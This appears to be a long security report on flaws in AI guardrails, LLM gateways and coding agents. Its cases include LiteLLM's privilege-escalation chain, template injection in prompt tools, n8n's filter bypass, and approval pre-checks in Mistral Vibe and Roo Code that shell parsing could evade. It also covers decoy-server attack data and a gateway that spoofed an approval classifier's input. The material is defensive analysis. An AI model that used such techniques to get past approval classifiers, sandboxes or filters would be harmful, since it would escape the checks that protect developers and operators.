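Many organisations probably don't realise that running the gateway can give someone control of its server. The work is mostly setting budgets, issuing keys and choosing guardrails, so a company might reasonably give it to somebody in finance or compliance whom it would never allow to log in to the server. Someone who controls the server can take the database password and the key that decrypts the credentials stored in the database. Red Hat rates CVE-2026-59821 well above the vendor's rating, even after accounting for the high privileges required, because the code could compromise everything in the gateway's process.

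Control of the server also lets an attacker change what passes through it. Obsidian Security demonstrated this by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to a gateway that Obsidian controlled. The gateway replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command on the developer's machine. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, approves such actions, so the gateway also altered the classifier's input. The developer typed only "hello", and Obsidian Security gained control of their computer. The attack needed no prompt injection, because the gateway replaced the model's reply directly. The extension that rewrote the traffic doesn't appear in the gateway's dashboard, where another administrator might have noticed it.

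People who were not administrators could sometimes reach the flawed code. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-59821, a gateway without a master key could treat any caller as an administrator. Attackers also tried to guess master keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes 569 requests to the test endpoint on the lab's decoy servers in under six weeks.

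On 11 June 2026, Obsidian Security published a chain of flaws that let an ordinary user run code on the server. The first, CVE-2026-47101, was in how the gateway handled virtual keys. A user who creates a key can list the gateway endpoints it may use, so that a key for one application can't do anything else. The list was meant only to narrow the user's existing permissions. But when a user's role didn't permit a request, the gateway checked the key's list and allowed the request if the endpoint was on it. The gateway also didn't compare the list with the user's role when it created the key. An ordinary user could therefore create a key that reached endpoints reserved for administrators.

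Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM's endpoints for live guardrails did not check the caller's role, because their code was written as if an earlier check had done so. An ordinary user could therefore save a guardrail and run code on the server without administrator rights.

Version 1.82.0 added a check of the caller's role at those endpoints, so an attacker first had to become an administrator. The second flaw in the chain, CVE-2026-47102, made that possible. LiteLLM let users update only their own account records, but it also let them change the role stored there. The administrator of a single organisation within the gateway could promote themselves directly, while an ordinary user needed the first flaw to reach the account-update endpoint.

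OSV's *CVE-2026-47102* (2026) lists the role flaw in versions before 1.83.10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026) gives 1.83.14 as the first version without the key flaw. An ordinary user on any version from 1.82.0 to 1.83.9 could therefore become an administrator and then escape the weak sandbox, so the administrator requirement was a weak defence on these versions. According to The Hacker News (2026), Obsidian Security demonstrated the full chain working but did not report attacks that used it.

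STAR Labs' research suggests that the role boundary stayed weak for some time after that. Pwn2Own let contestants start with an ordinary user's key, so the team needed a way to use that key to take control of the server. BerriAI repeatedly closed the routes that the team found, sometimes within days, but the team kept finding others. On 1.83.10, a fault in the invitation system allowed an ordinary user to obtain an administrator's key. On 1.83.14, a fault in how the gateway stored logging settings exposed the master key itself. BerriAI fixed this fault in its source code, but a patched build of 1.83.14 from 8 May didn't include the fix. Obsidian Security and The Hacker News both advise upgrading to 1.83.14, which closes the chain that Obsidian published, but an operator who stopped at that version would still have been exposed to the theft of the master key.

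From version 1.83.7 onwards, all of STAR Labs' attacks ran code by registering a tool server, so even a perfect guardrail sandbox would not have stopped them. The objection is therefore largely right about hostile administrators on current versions, and Obsidian Security sensibly advises treating the administrator role as equivalent to access to the server running LiteLLM. But the sandbox can still protect an honest administrator who copies a guardrail function from a forum or a chatbot without understanding every line.

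## Case reports: template injection in prompt-building and testing tools

Everyone involved knew that LiteLLM's custom guardrails were Python code. A prompt template looks more like a form letter, so developers can easily forget that a program evaluates parts of it. Since 2024, researchers have reported template injection in several tools that build prompts, serve models or test AI systems. There appears to be no public report of it in a production moderation filter, so these cases are only indirect evidence about filters.

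### How a template engine fills a prompt

Jinja, the template engine that NeMo Guardrails and many other Python tools use, takes a template and a set of named values. It copies the template's ordinary text unchanged and evaluates anything between double curly braces as an expression, which is usually the name of a value to insert. It inserts the values without looking for expressions inside them.

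NVIDIA's sample prompt for a model-based filter contains the line `User message: "{{ user_input }}"`. Suppose a customer asks an assistant, "Why does my page show {{ name }}?" If the application passes this question to Jinja as the value of `user_input`, Jinja inserts it without evaluating the braces inside it, so the filter's model reads exactly what the customer typed.

Suppose a programmer pastes the customer's question into the template itself before calling Jinja. Jinja then treats `name` as another blank to fill. If the application supplies no value for `name`, Jinja by default inserts nothing, and the model receives "Why does my page show ?" This only garbles the question, but the server has evaluated an expression that the customer wrote.

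An attacker can write expressions that reach functions for running commands on the server, much as X41 D-Sec and STAR Labs did from inside LiteLLM's sandbox. Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks many of these lookups, but developers have to choose it.

Passing text as a value protects only the engine and does nothing against prompt injection.

### CVE-2026-34172: a chat message parsed as a template

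Giskard is an open-source toolkit for testing AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The `chat` method in its agent library adds a message to a conversation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34172*, the method treated any text it received as a Jinja template and evaluated it without a sandbox.

This lets a tester write one question with blanks and fill them differently on each run. But neither the method's name nor the name of its argument, `message`, suggests a template, so a developer would reasonably expect to be able to pass it a user's message.

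The flaw is dangerous only if a developer passes other people's text to the method, for example by building a chatbot on the library. Anyone who can write to that chatbot can then run commands on its server. Unlike the flaws in Guardrails AI and LiteLLM, this one requires only an ordinary chat message. Live chatbots are not the library's main purpose, and there is no public estimate of how many people used it for them.

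OSV's *GHSA-frv4-x25r-588m* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 under CVSS 4.0, which has a separate metric for conditions that must already hold at the target. It lists versions up to 0.3.3 and two early 1.0 test releases as affected. The flaw is fixed in 0.3.4 and, for the test releases, in 1.0.2b1.

The fix replaced the ordinary Jinja environment with the sandboxed one. The advisory describes no change to how `chat` reads its argument, so the method apparently still parses messages as templates. If so, curly braces in a user's question can still garble it, and only the sandbox prevents a malicious message from running code. Developers can avoid both problems by writing a fixed template and passing the user's text through the library's separate method for values, which was safe even before the fix.

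The NVD's machine-readable list of affected products misspells the package's name as "giskard-agent" in two places. The correct name, "giskard-agents", appears only once, for a test release. An automated scanner that matches names exactly could therefore miss the stable versions.

Less than three weeks later, an advisory described the same mistake in another Giskard package, which is used to write checks on AI systems. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40320* (2026), the package's ConformityCheck class evaluated the text of a check's rule as a template. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a guardrail, because the hostile text would be in the rule the tool is supposed to enforce, as in the eval flaw in RAIL files.

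It was also much harder to exploit than the flaw in `chat`. The package runs on a developer's own machine and offers no network service, so an attacker would have to change a check's definition and wait for the developer to run the tests. Version 1.0.2b1 of the package fixes the flaw. Its rating of 7.8 is slightly higher than that of the `chat` flaw, but it uses CVSS 3.1, so the two scores can't be compared fairly.

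Other libraries have had similar flaws. Banks, a Python library for writing prompts, used unsandboxed Jinja until version 2.4.2. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing of flaws by type, describes the risk to applications that pass a user's text as the template. Banks is presented as a template language, so its users had more warning than Giskard's. Haystack, a framework for building AI applications, had already made the same fix, moving several components to the sandbox in version 2.3.1, according to Miggo's *CVE-2024-41950*.

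### When users are supposed to write the template

Some products let users write or edit prompts. These products have to evaluate untrusted templates safely, because they cannot treat everything a user types as a value.

spacy-llm connects language models to spaCy, a Python library for analysing text. It accepts a prompt template as a setting, and GCVE's *GHSA-793V-GXFP-9Q9H* (2025) describes how an attacker could run code by supplying a hostile one. Versions up to 0.7.2 are affected and 0.7.3 contains the fix. The advisory is a single sentence and does not explain how an attacker would come to control the setting. A researcher who writes their own template has little to fear, while a website that lets visitors write one would be exposed.

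Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, use this flaw as their main illustration. They studied 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components and found no new types of coding weakness. Code injection was the most common type, with 24 cases. They argue that such labels miss the model's role, and that attacks on spacy-llm work through "template-based prompts and model-generated content". They are right about the template, but the role of model-generated content in this flaw is doubtful, because the advisory mentions only the template field. A program fills a template before it sends the prompt to a model, so the attack would work even if the model never answered.

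The spacy-llm flaw is listed as code injection (CWE-94) in Shifat and colleagues' data, while the Giskard flaws are labeled template injection (CWE-1336). Anyone counting cases by searching for only one of these numbers would miss some.

LiteLLM also had a template injection flaw, separate from the ones in its custom guardrails. The gateway let users test a prompt template before saving it, and it evaluated the template without a sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42203*, the endpoint required only a valid key. An ordinary user could therefore run code inside the gateway's process, where the providers' keys might be.

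The flaw affected versions from 1.80.5 until 1.83.7, which switched to a sandboxed environment. Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026) reprints the vendor's advice for people who could not upgrade, which was to block the endpoint and review which keys should have access to prompt management.

Template injection can also expose data without full code execution. LangChain, a widely used framework for AI applications, supports several template formats, including f-strings, a simple notation built into Python. According to an advisory republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, an attacker who controlled an f-string template could read the internals of objects passed to it, but controlling only the values was not enough. LangChain responded by validating these templates, but an April 2026 entry under MITRE's template-injection number describes the validation as incomplete. In LangChainGo,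 a version for the Go programming language, the template engine had commands for including other files. NVD's *CVE-2025-9556* describes how a prompt could use them to read files on the server.

### CVE-2025-27516 and the limits of a sandbox

Most of these fixes moved templates into Jinja's sandbox, which has had flaws of its own. The sandbox checks what a template tries to look up or call. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-27516*, one of Jinja's built-in filters (small functions that a template can apply to a value) could fetch part of an object without this check. An attacker who controlled the template could therefore run any Python code. Jinja 3.1.6 made the filter use the check too.

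Another gap in the sandbox had become public less than three months earlier. OSV's *GHSA-q2x7-8rv6-6q7h* (2024) lists Jinja 3.1.5 as the version that fixed it. Anyone who upgraded in December 2024 therefore had to upgrade again in March. Tools that rely on the sandbox need the newer version too. Giskard's fix, for instance, gives much less protection on a machine that still has Jinja 3.1.5.

OSV's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) rates the flaw 5.4, or medium. That seems fair for Jinja as a whole, since most applications use templates that their own developers wrote and attackers cannot change. The rating is far too low for a product that lets users write templates.

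GitLab's AI Gateway is the server that connects the AI features of GitLab, a software development platform, to language models. Users can define "flows", which are configured tasks for AI agents, and a flow can contain its own prompt template. In February 2026, GitLab (2026) announced that the gateway had expanded these templates unsafely, so a logged-in user could crash it or run code on it. Joern Schneeweisz, a GitLab employee, had found the flaw.

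A second flaw, CVE-2026-90970, followed in October. GitLab's notice describes it as an escape from the "prompt template sandbox", so it was in template handling. An attacker whose account had access to GitLab's agent platform could use a specially written flow configuration to run commands on the gateway. GitLab rated both flaws 9.9 out of 10. *Vulnérabilité dans GitLab*, a notice from the French government's computer security team, CERT-FR, dates GitLab's bulletin to 2 October.

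The October flaw affected versions from 18.1.6 onwards, including all three releases that had fixed the February one, so organisations that had upgraded in February were still exposed. The fixed versions are 19.2.4, 19.3.2 and 19.4.1. GitLab patched the gateways it hosts, so only customers who run their own had to act. The notice does not name the template engine or describe the escape, and there is no evidence that either of Jinja's known flaws was involved.

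A sandbox is still well worth having, because an attacker then needs a new flaw or an outdated installation instead of just a few well-known expressions. But the two GitLab cases are a good reason to let people write templates on a server that holds valuable keys only if they really need to.

### Templates inside model files

Chat models take conversations in a particular layout, with markers showing who wrote each part, and a model's file often includes a Jinja template that produces this layout. The software that runs the model evaluates the template, so an attacker can attack that software by distributing a model file with a malicious template.

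SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, had this flaw in a feature that sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described it in April 2026 as CVE-2026-5760. An attack required the operator to download and load a malicious model, whose template then ran without a sandbox when a request reached the sorting feature. CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers and had no patch to offer, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so a fix evidently came later.

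This was at least the third such case. The Hacker News (2026) connects it to a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, another library for running models, and to one that vLLM, a model server, fixed in late 2025. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392*, llama-cpp-python likewise read the template from the model file and evaluated it without a sandbox.

These cases are relevant to guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is acceptable. Organisations download many of them from the same public sites as other models and run them with the same software. On a vulnerable server, a guard model with a hostile template would be as dangerous as any other model with one. No public advisory seems to describe such a guard model, but the flaw would probably be listed under the name of the server software, as SGLang's was, so a search for guard models could miss it.

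### How far the evidence extends to filters

Model-based filters build prompts much as the tools above do, though probably not all of them use Jinja. *Prompt & Content Catalog*, the reference page for a Mozilla.ai library that gives developers a single interface to many guardrails, includes a default filter prompt with a placeholder for the policy. The placeholder's single braces suggest a simpler notation than Jinja's, so not every filter with placeholders carries the same risk.

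NeMo Guardrails uses Jinja but avoids Giskard's mistake. Its documented prompts take the user's message as a value, and the library renders them in Jinja's sandbox, so Jinja should not evaluate an expression that a customer types into the chat. An attacker would need to change the prompt template itself, and anyone with that access could already rewrite the filter's rules.

Some less widely used or in-house filter plausibly makes the mistake, because it takes only one wrong argument in one function call, and several established projects have made it. However, this is an inference from shared design, and the best-documented filter is a counterexample. The lack of advisories is also weaker evidence about commercial moderation services than about open-source libraries, because a company that runs the filter on its own servers can fix a flaw without any action from customers and may never publish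 a notice.

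## Case reports: filters that are misled or do not run

A guardrail can fail without letting an attacker take over a server. A filter in the automation platform n8n could be misled into passing harmful text, and two checks in LiteLLM never examined the text at all. In the coding agent Mistral Vibe, the check examined only part of what the agent was about to do. Vendors and researchers agree that a missing check is a software flaw, but they disagree about whether a check that can be misled is also one.

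### How a model-based filter is assembled

The prompt for a model-based filter usually contains the rules, the text to judge and a required answer format. For the shop's parcel assistant, the rules might be "Customers may ask about orders, deliveries and refunds. Block anything else." The answer might be yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary program blocks the message if the answer is yes or the score is high.

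The program needs a fixed format because it can't interpret a paragraph of prose. It can also reject any answer that doesn't fit the format, which catches some failures. But if an attacker gets the model to answer "no" when it should answer "yes", the answer still fits the format and the program lets the message through.

Databases had a similar problem with text that mixed commands and data, and the reliable solution is to send the two separately. A program can send a query with a blank in it and then the customer's name, so the database never reads the name as part of the query. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around the message, or use the separate fields that many model providers offer for developers' and users' text. But the markers are only more text, and the provider's software joins the fields into one sequence before the model processes them. Training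 makes models give more weight to the developer's part, which helps a lot, but this is a learned tendency and can fail.

A filter can't ignore all instructions in the text it judges, because it has to read them to decide whether they are malicious. Research has repeatedly shown that attackers can mislead model-based filters.

### The Guardrails node in n8n

In n8n, users build automated workflows out of steps called nodes. One node might receive a customer's email, the next might have a language model draft a reply, and a third might send it. Version 1.119 added a Guardrails node that checks text passing through a workflow. C# Corner's *New Guardrails Node Release Ensures Your AI Stays on Track* describes keyword blocking and a detector for attempts to get around a model's protections, with adjustable prompts and thresholds.

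In a very short advisory on 26 February 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w* (2026), n8n disclosed that someone using such a workflow could write an input that "bypasses the default guardrail instructions". An attacker needs no account, only a way to send text to a workflow that contains the node. The word "default" leaves it unclear whether users who had written their own instructions were also exposed.

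If the next node in the workflow only drafts an email for an employee to read, a bypass may produce nothing worse than a strange draft, but a bypass could cost money if that node issues refunds.

Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. n8n's release notes list the change as "Improve Guardrails validation", alongside an entry about a broken menu in another node. GitLab's *GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w* (2026) links the advisory to the same code change. An administrator who read only the release notes would have had no reason to think the upgrade was urgent.

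"Validation" could mean checking the user's text or the model's answer. CVE Reports' *n8n Guardrail Bypass* (2026) says the node separated its rules poorly from the user's text and was too lenient about the format of the model's answer. This explanation is plausible given how these filters work, but n8n's advisory doesn't confirm it, and the article's severity score differs from both scores in the advisory.

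For users who could not upgrade immediately, n8n suggested limiting access to trusted users, and reviewing what a bypass would allow and adjusting the workflow accordingly. It warned that these measures "do not fully remediate the risk" and were only for the short term. Limiting access is of little use to a public chatbot, which has a filter because its operator can't trust everyone who writes to it. Reviewing the workflow is much better advice, and still applies after the upgrade. For example, a shop that requires an employee to approve large refunds is safer whether or not the filter works.

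GitLab lists every version before 2.10.0 as affected, including those older than 1.119, which had no Guardrails node. A scanner that relies on this range will warn some people about a feature they don't have.

The bypass flaw in n8n's Guardrail node had no CVE number at first. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56349* (2026) shows that VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVE numbers, reserved one on 20 June and published the entry on 15 July. Corgea's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* lists the CVE number alongside the flaw's other identifier. Anyone who followed only the CVE catalogue learned of the flaw almost 20 weeks after n8n's own notice.

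### CVE-2026-12797: a word list that LiteLLM never consulted

The LiteLLM gateway offers a banned-keyword check, which blocks requests containing words on an administrator's list. It can also send text to Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. Up to version 1.82.5, neither check examined ordinary chat requests.

The cause was a label mismatch. The gateway assigns each request an internal type label, which both checks used to decide whether they applied. But they checked for a different label from the one the gateway gave to ordinary chat requests. According to Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, the comparison always failed, and the checks exited without scanning anything.

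A customer who happened to use a banned word got past these checks as easily as an attacker would. The official description in OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) attributes the flaw to "manipulation" of the prompt and warns that an exploit is public, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the checks worked until somebody sent a specially written message.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* gives a clearer account, in which administrators believe their checks are active "but no input validation actually runs." Red Hat says the flaw does not lead to code execution or data theft, and calls it a problem of confidence in the controls. That seems right, because a company that believes a filter is in place might open an assistant to the public or connect it to a more permissive model.

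Eric-c reported the flaw to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on 23 April 2026, and VulDB accepted the report on 20 June. The CVE entry, which appeared the next day, gives 1.82.5 as the last affected version but does not list a fixed one. To check whether a particular installation is affected, an administrator can send a harmless test message containing a listed word through the gateway.

### Why a missing check is hard to notice

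A check that silently stops running is harder to notice than a gateway crash, which gives customers errors that somebody usually investigates within minutes. With the check off, customers still get normal answers, perhaps slightly faster than before. The only symptom is that the filter blocks nothing, which also happens when users are behaving well.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 messages a day and one message in 10,000 contains a banned word. A working filter would then block a message about once every ten days. It would have roughly a 50% chance of going a week without a block, so a quiet week is no cause for alarm. Its chance of going 30 days without one would be about 5%. An administrator would have to be counting blocks to notice such a gap, and many people probably look at a filter's records only after something has gone wrong.

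Automated tests can miss the problem too. A programmer who tests the keyword function on its own will naturally give it the label that the function expects, and the test will pass. The mismatch appears only if a test sends a request through the whole gateway. Usage figures could have been another clue for the Azure check, since a moderation service that receives no requests should show no usage.

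A bug in Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral, had the opposite effect. In Vibe's "smart approve" mode, a classifier decides which of the agent's actions can go ahead without asking the developer. If the developer had chosen another company's model for the session, Vibe sent the classifier's requests to the wrong address. As in LiteLLM, the check did not run, but Vibe asked the developer about every action that needed one, which made the bug easier to spot.

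### Mistral Vibe: approving part of a command

Vibe also had flaws that let actions through. A coding agent runs commands on a developer's computer and would be tiresome to use if it asked permission for each one. Smart approve therefore has a pre-check that immediately approves harmless-looking commands and leaves the rest to the classifier.

Mistral (2026) fixed two gaps in this pre-check in version 2.25.1, released on 9 September. The pre-check had approved some commands that display file contents or earlier changes to files, even though the output could include a password or key. It also checked only part of certain commands for the paths of secret files, so it could approve a command that accessed one. The pre-check now checks the whole command, and commands that display file contents go to the classifier.

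Three days later, version 2.25.4 fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-109429. Vibe analysed the text of each command to decide whether it needed approval, then passed the command to the Bash shell to run. Vibe's analysis and Bash could interpret the same text differently, so according to *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Vibe could detect only a permitted command while Bash also ran a hidden one. LiteLLM's home-made sandbox had a similar weakness because it also checked code by its source text before running it.

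The advisory for CVE-2026-109429 came out a month after the fix. It was one of five that Cornelißen found between 13 and 16 October 2026 for coding agents and a toolkit for building them. Roo Code, another coding agent, also approved commands that Bash interpreted differently. If a developer had turned on automatic approval, an attacker could exploit this through instructions hidden in a project's files. Roo Code's maintainers had archived it in May, so no fix is coming and users have to switch to another tool.

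An attacker can exploit these flaws without fooling a model's judgement. The most reliable fix is to make the check and the program that runs the command use the same interpretation of it, or to ask the developer whenever the check is inconclusive.

### Is a misled filter a software vulnerability?

LiteLLM's missing check is easy to classify, since the code didn't do what its settings specified and a programmer could correct it. A model-based filter is harder to classify because its code may work as written while the model gives the wrong answer.

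MITRE's definition of prompt injection, CWE-1427, supports treating this as a vulnerability. The definition, as quoted in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, places the flaw in how a product builds its prompts, which causes the model to "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". On this view, the model's failure results from a design decision, and the developer is responsible for it.

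GCVE lists 19 CVE entries under CWE-1427, including some that vendors assigned to their own products. GitLab assigned one in October 2026 after an employee found that a user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions. The agent could then run commands that appeared to come from somebody else. Amazon assigned another in August for its Strands agent tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves Python code before it runs. Both companies released fixed versions. CISA recorded the technical impact of both flaws as "total".

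In both cases, though, the injected text caused something to happen outside the model, and ordinary code could have prevented it. The n8n advisory describes no effect beyond the bypass. It lists the flaw as improper input validation (CWE-20) and protection mechanism failure (CWE-693), while VulnCheck's *n8n* lists only CWE-20. The advisory does not use CWE-1427, although the bypass probably involved prompt injection.

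Government catalogues also list the n8n flaw, in NVD's *CVE-2026-56349* and in *CVE-2026-56349* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. These entries are only weak evidence that either body has taken a side, because both repeat VulnCheck's description, and INCIBE's still carried a note that the text was awaiting translation into Spanish.

The opposing argument is that a model will always make some mistakes, and no patch can remove them all. Every input filter in Unit 42's tests missed some malicious prompts. It would be absurd to give each miss a CVE number, and users could not upgrade to a version that caught every malicious prompt. MITRE's definition has the same problem. If no way of building a prompt guarantees that a model will keep rules and data apart, then almost every product that shows outside text to a model has the weakness, and the label is of little use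 in describing any one of them.

Vendors have made related arguments about the approval checks in coding assistants. *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, by danusminimus, quotes guidance from the coding tool Cursor on its list of pre-approved commands: "The allowlist is best-effort — bypasses are possible."

A 2026 dispute concerned approval prompts that could name a harmless file when the edit would change a sensitive one. The security company Wiz reported the problem to six vendors. According to *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026), Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed it, and Cursor issued a CVE number. Anthropic replied that the case was "outside our threat model" because a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

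Anthropic's argument is about what users should be responsible for and doesn't depend on models being fallible. It is rather weak here, because a user can hardly take responsibility for changing a file that wasn't named in the prompt. An assistant can look up a file's real location before asking for approval, as Wiz recommended, which requires no improvement in the model.

The companies also don't divide neatly into those that accept such reports and those that reject them. In September 2025 Anthropic fixed an error in how Claude Code parsed commands, which had let an untrusted command run without the usual confirmation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) credits NVIDIA's AI red team with reporting it. Cursor issued a CVE number for the misleading file names but, within weeks of that dispute becoming public, declined to treat another report as a vulnerability.

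In most cases, a flaw can reasonably be called a vulnerability if changing the code would remove its cause. By that standard, the flaws in LiteLLM and Mistral Vibe are vulnerabilities, and so are the misleading approval prompts. A single wrong verdict from a model is not, and published error rates describe that problem better than a list of CVE numbers. The n8n flaw is probably a vulnerability too, because n8n found something in the node's code to correct, but n8n's brief notices make it hard to be certain.

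Whether a vendor classifies a flaw as a security problem affects what users find out. In July 2026 the security company Manifold told Cursor that its command-line agent let a downloaded project run commands before the agent asked whether the developer trusted the project. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor changed this behaviour within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact. Cursor objected that the attack required a user to open a hostile project and that Manifold had not shown how to bypass the trust check. Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog didn't mention the new build, so people on older versions had no official warning. Manifold also said that the project's setup commands still ran outside the sandbox after the update.

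An advisory for a model-based filter can also mislead people. A scanner that checks version numbers will stop warning about n8n once an administrator installs 2.10.0. That is correct for the disclosed flaw, but the node may still use a model to judge text from strangers, and the scanner can't measure how often the model is wrong.

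## Observation of deployed systems: internet scans and decoy servers

An advisory describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, but not how many installations are exposed or whether anyone attacks them. Researchers scan the internet to study exposure, and run decoy servers that record whatever strangers send them to study attacks. Nearly all the public data on guardrail code comes from one product, the LiteLLM gateway. Attackers have tried to exploit its custom-code guardrails, but nobody has publicly confirmed a break-in through them.

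### Default administrator keys

Setting LiteLLM's master key also turns on authentication, so before version 1.82.0 a gateway without a master key could treat every caller as an administrator. The setup guide uses an example key, with a comment that operators should replace it before any real use.

In *Off Guard*, Cohen and Shriki (2026) report that their employer, Wiz, scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example key or needed no key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) adds that Wiz found the gateways in February through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The operators of 191 of the 294 gateways had set no key, so those gateways would have accepted anything. The other 103 still had the example key from the guide.

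The scan covered only gateways that an outsider could reach. According to Wiz's data, LiteLLM is in about a third of cloud environments, so most installations are probably on private networks and outside the sample.

Some of the 294 may also have been decoys. A decoy is especially likely to accept the example key, because its owner wants attackers to come in. If 30 of the 294 were decoys, the share among real gateways would fall only slightly, from 9.6% to 8.7%. When Wiz scanned again in August, it found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, but most looked like decoys or test systems, so there is no usable current figure.

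Criminal IP, which runs a similar search engine, counted more than 2,000 exposed LiteLLM gateways in April 2026. It searched only LiteLLM's default port, so it probably missed some. It considers them all misconfigured. That seems too strict, because a company could have good reasons to let remote staff reach a gateway that has a strong key.

### How many of these gateways had a guardrail flaw

Cohen and Shriki write that an attacker effectively needed no login to run code on the 294 gateways through CVE-2026-59821, the missing checks on live guardrails, but this can be true only of gateways that had the flaw. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) is more precise, stating that the default key gives control of the server on versions before 1.82.0. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 294 ran an affected version.

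The number of vulnerable gateways is hard to estimate, but it is probably well below 294. Version 1.82.0 came out in February, the month of the scan, so few of the gateways can have been running it. OSV's record lists every earlier release as affected, which would make nearly all 294 vulnerable. But the record also marks the version that introduced the flaw as unknown, and its list goes back to 0.1.0, which almost certainly had no custom-code guardrails. Zenity Labs gives 1.81.8 as the first version with the weak sandbox in the test endpoint. If live guardrails arrived at about the same time, only nine regular releases were vulnerable, and many operators update slowly, so their gateways may have been running older versions.

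The remaining gateways were still in trouble, because a stranger could use the organisation's model accounts at its expense.

The scan is also relevant to the flaw's severity. LiteLLM's maintainers rated CVE-2026-59821 at 2.1 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs high privileges. Their security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key. But the maintainers bear some responsibility here, because their own guide supplied the key and their software treated a missing key as permission for everyone. They also rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which is hard to reconcile with the advisory's description of the flaw.

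### Probes and exploits at the guardrail test endpoint

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, runs decoys that imitate gateways, model servers and agents on several cloud providers. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, recorded 569 requests from eight addresses to LiteLLM's guardrail test endpoint between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Every request contained Python code. The senders tried 47 different master keys, all defaults or obvious guesses, and 64 requests had no key.

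Of the 569 requests, 520 arrived on 15 April and were identical. Each contained a trivial guardrail that returned a fixed marker. A normal reply would have shown the sender that the key was valid and that the endpoint ran submitted code. These requests were probes and did not include an attempt to escape the sandbox.

That leaves at most 49 requests that attempted anything worse. In May, other addresses sent code meant to escape the sandbox through CVE-2026-40217. Some of it was written to copy the gateway's environment variables, where operators often keep the model providers' keys, and some to run commands on the server. LiteLLM's deny-list would have stopped the crudest versions.

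To find out whether the rest would have worked, Zenity Labs replayed them against its own copy of LiteLLM 1.83.0. One returned a secret that the researchers had planted, and another ran its command. So at least some of the May requests would have succeeded against a real gateway that ran an affected version and had a guessable key. The decoys can't show whether the senders ever found such a gateway.

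Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* draws stronger conclusions from the same data. It describes "active exploitation" within five days of the flaw's disclosure on 10 April, and a progression that points to "a practiced exploit chain, not opportunistic scanning". But only the probes arrived on the fifth day. The escapes came at least three weeks after disclosure and from different addresses, so there is little reason to assume the same people sent both.

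The probes may not have come from criminals. Wiz's scan in February tried a default key on thousands of strangers' servers, and it would have been hard to distinguish from an attack in a decoy's logs. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, judged that security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind one set of attacks on AI servers. It was more worried about a separate campaign to find misconfigured gateways to commercial models, which began on 28 December 2025 and made 80,469 connections from two IP addresses in eleven days. People were therefore looking for such gateways months before the LiteLLM guardrail flaws became public.

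### Attacks on other parts of the same gateways

Zenity's decoys recorded far more requests to an endpoint that checks whether a model's settings work. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,721 requests from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June, all but 17 of them to this endpoint. A flaw in the endpoint let a caller make the gateway send its own keys to a server the caller chose.

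This is nearly five times the number of requests to the guardrail endpoint, but the danger isn't necessarily five times as great, because a single automated tool appears to have sent almost all of the larger set, typically exactly 159 requests from each address. Comparing the number of addresses (21 against eight) is slightly fairer, although one person can rent many. Six of the eight addresses that tried the guardrail endpoint also attacked other LiteLLM administration functions. Their operators seem to have been working through a list of known weaknesses that included the guardrail tester.

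Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on a separate set of decoys. Attackers used two flaws in LiteLLM's support for MCP tool servers. A login check accepted any invalid key, and an endpoint for testing a tool server's settings ran whatever command those settings contained. Attackers used the endpoint to install a cryptocurrency miner. They also used the default master key to find out which models a decoy could reach. Wiz mentions no attack on guardrail code, but it gives no request counts, so it could have left out a few probes.

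The flawed endpoints for guardrails, model connections and tool servers all let someone try a setting before saving it, as did the endpoint with LiteLLM's template injection flaw. The server has to carry out the risky operation in order to test it, even though developers may think of a test button as a minor convenience.

Wiz also saw prompt injection against decoys running LangChain, Flowise and other agent software. The attackers were apparently trying to make an agent run a command that would contact their server. Some sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the decoy. Wiz didn't capture the prompts and inferred their likely wording from the commands that ran. Wiz doesn't mention a filter in front of these agents, so the attacks are evidence about agents with too much access rather than about guardrails.

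### Break-ins at real organisations

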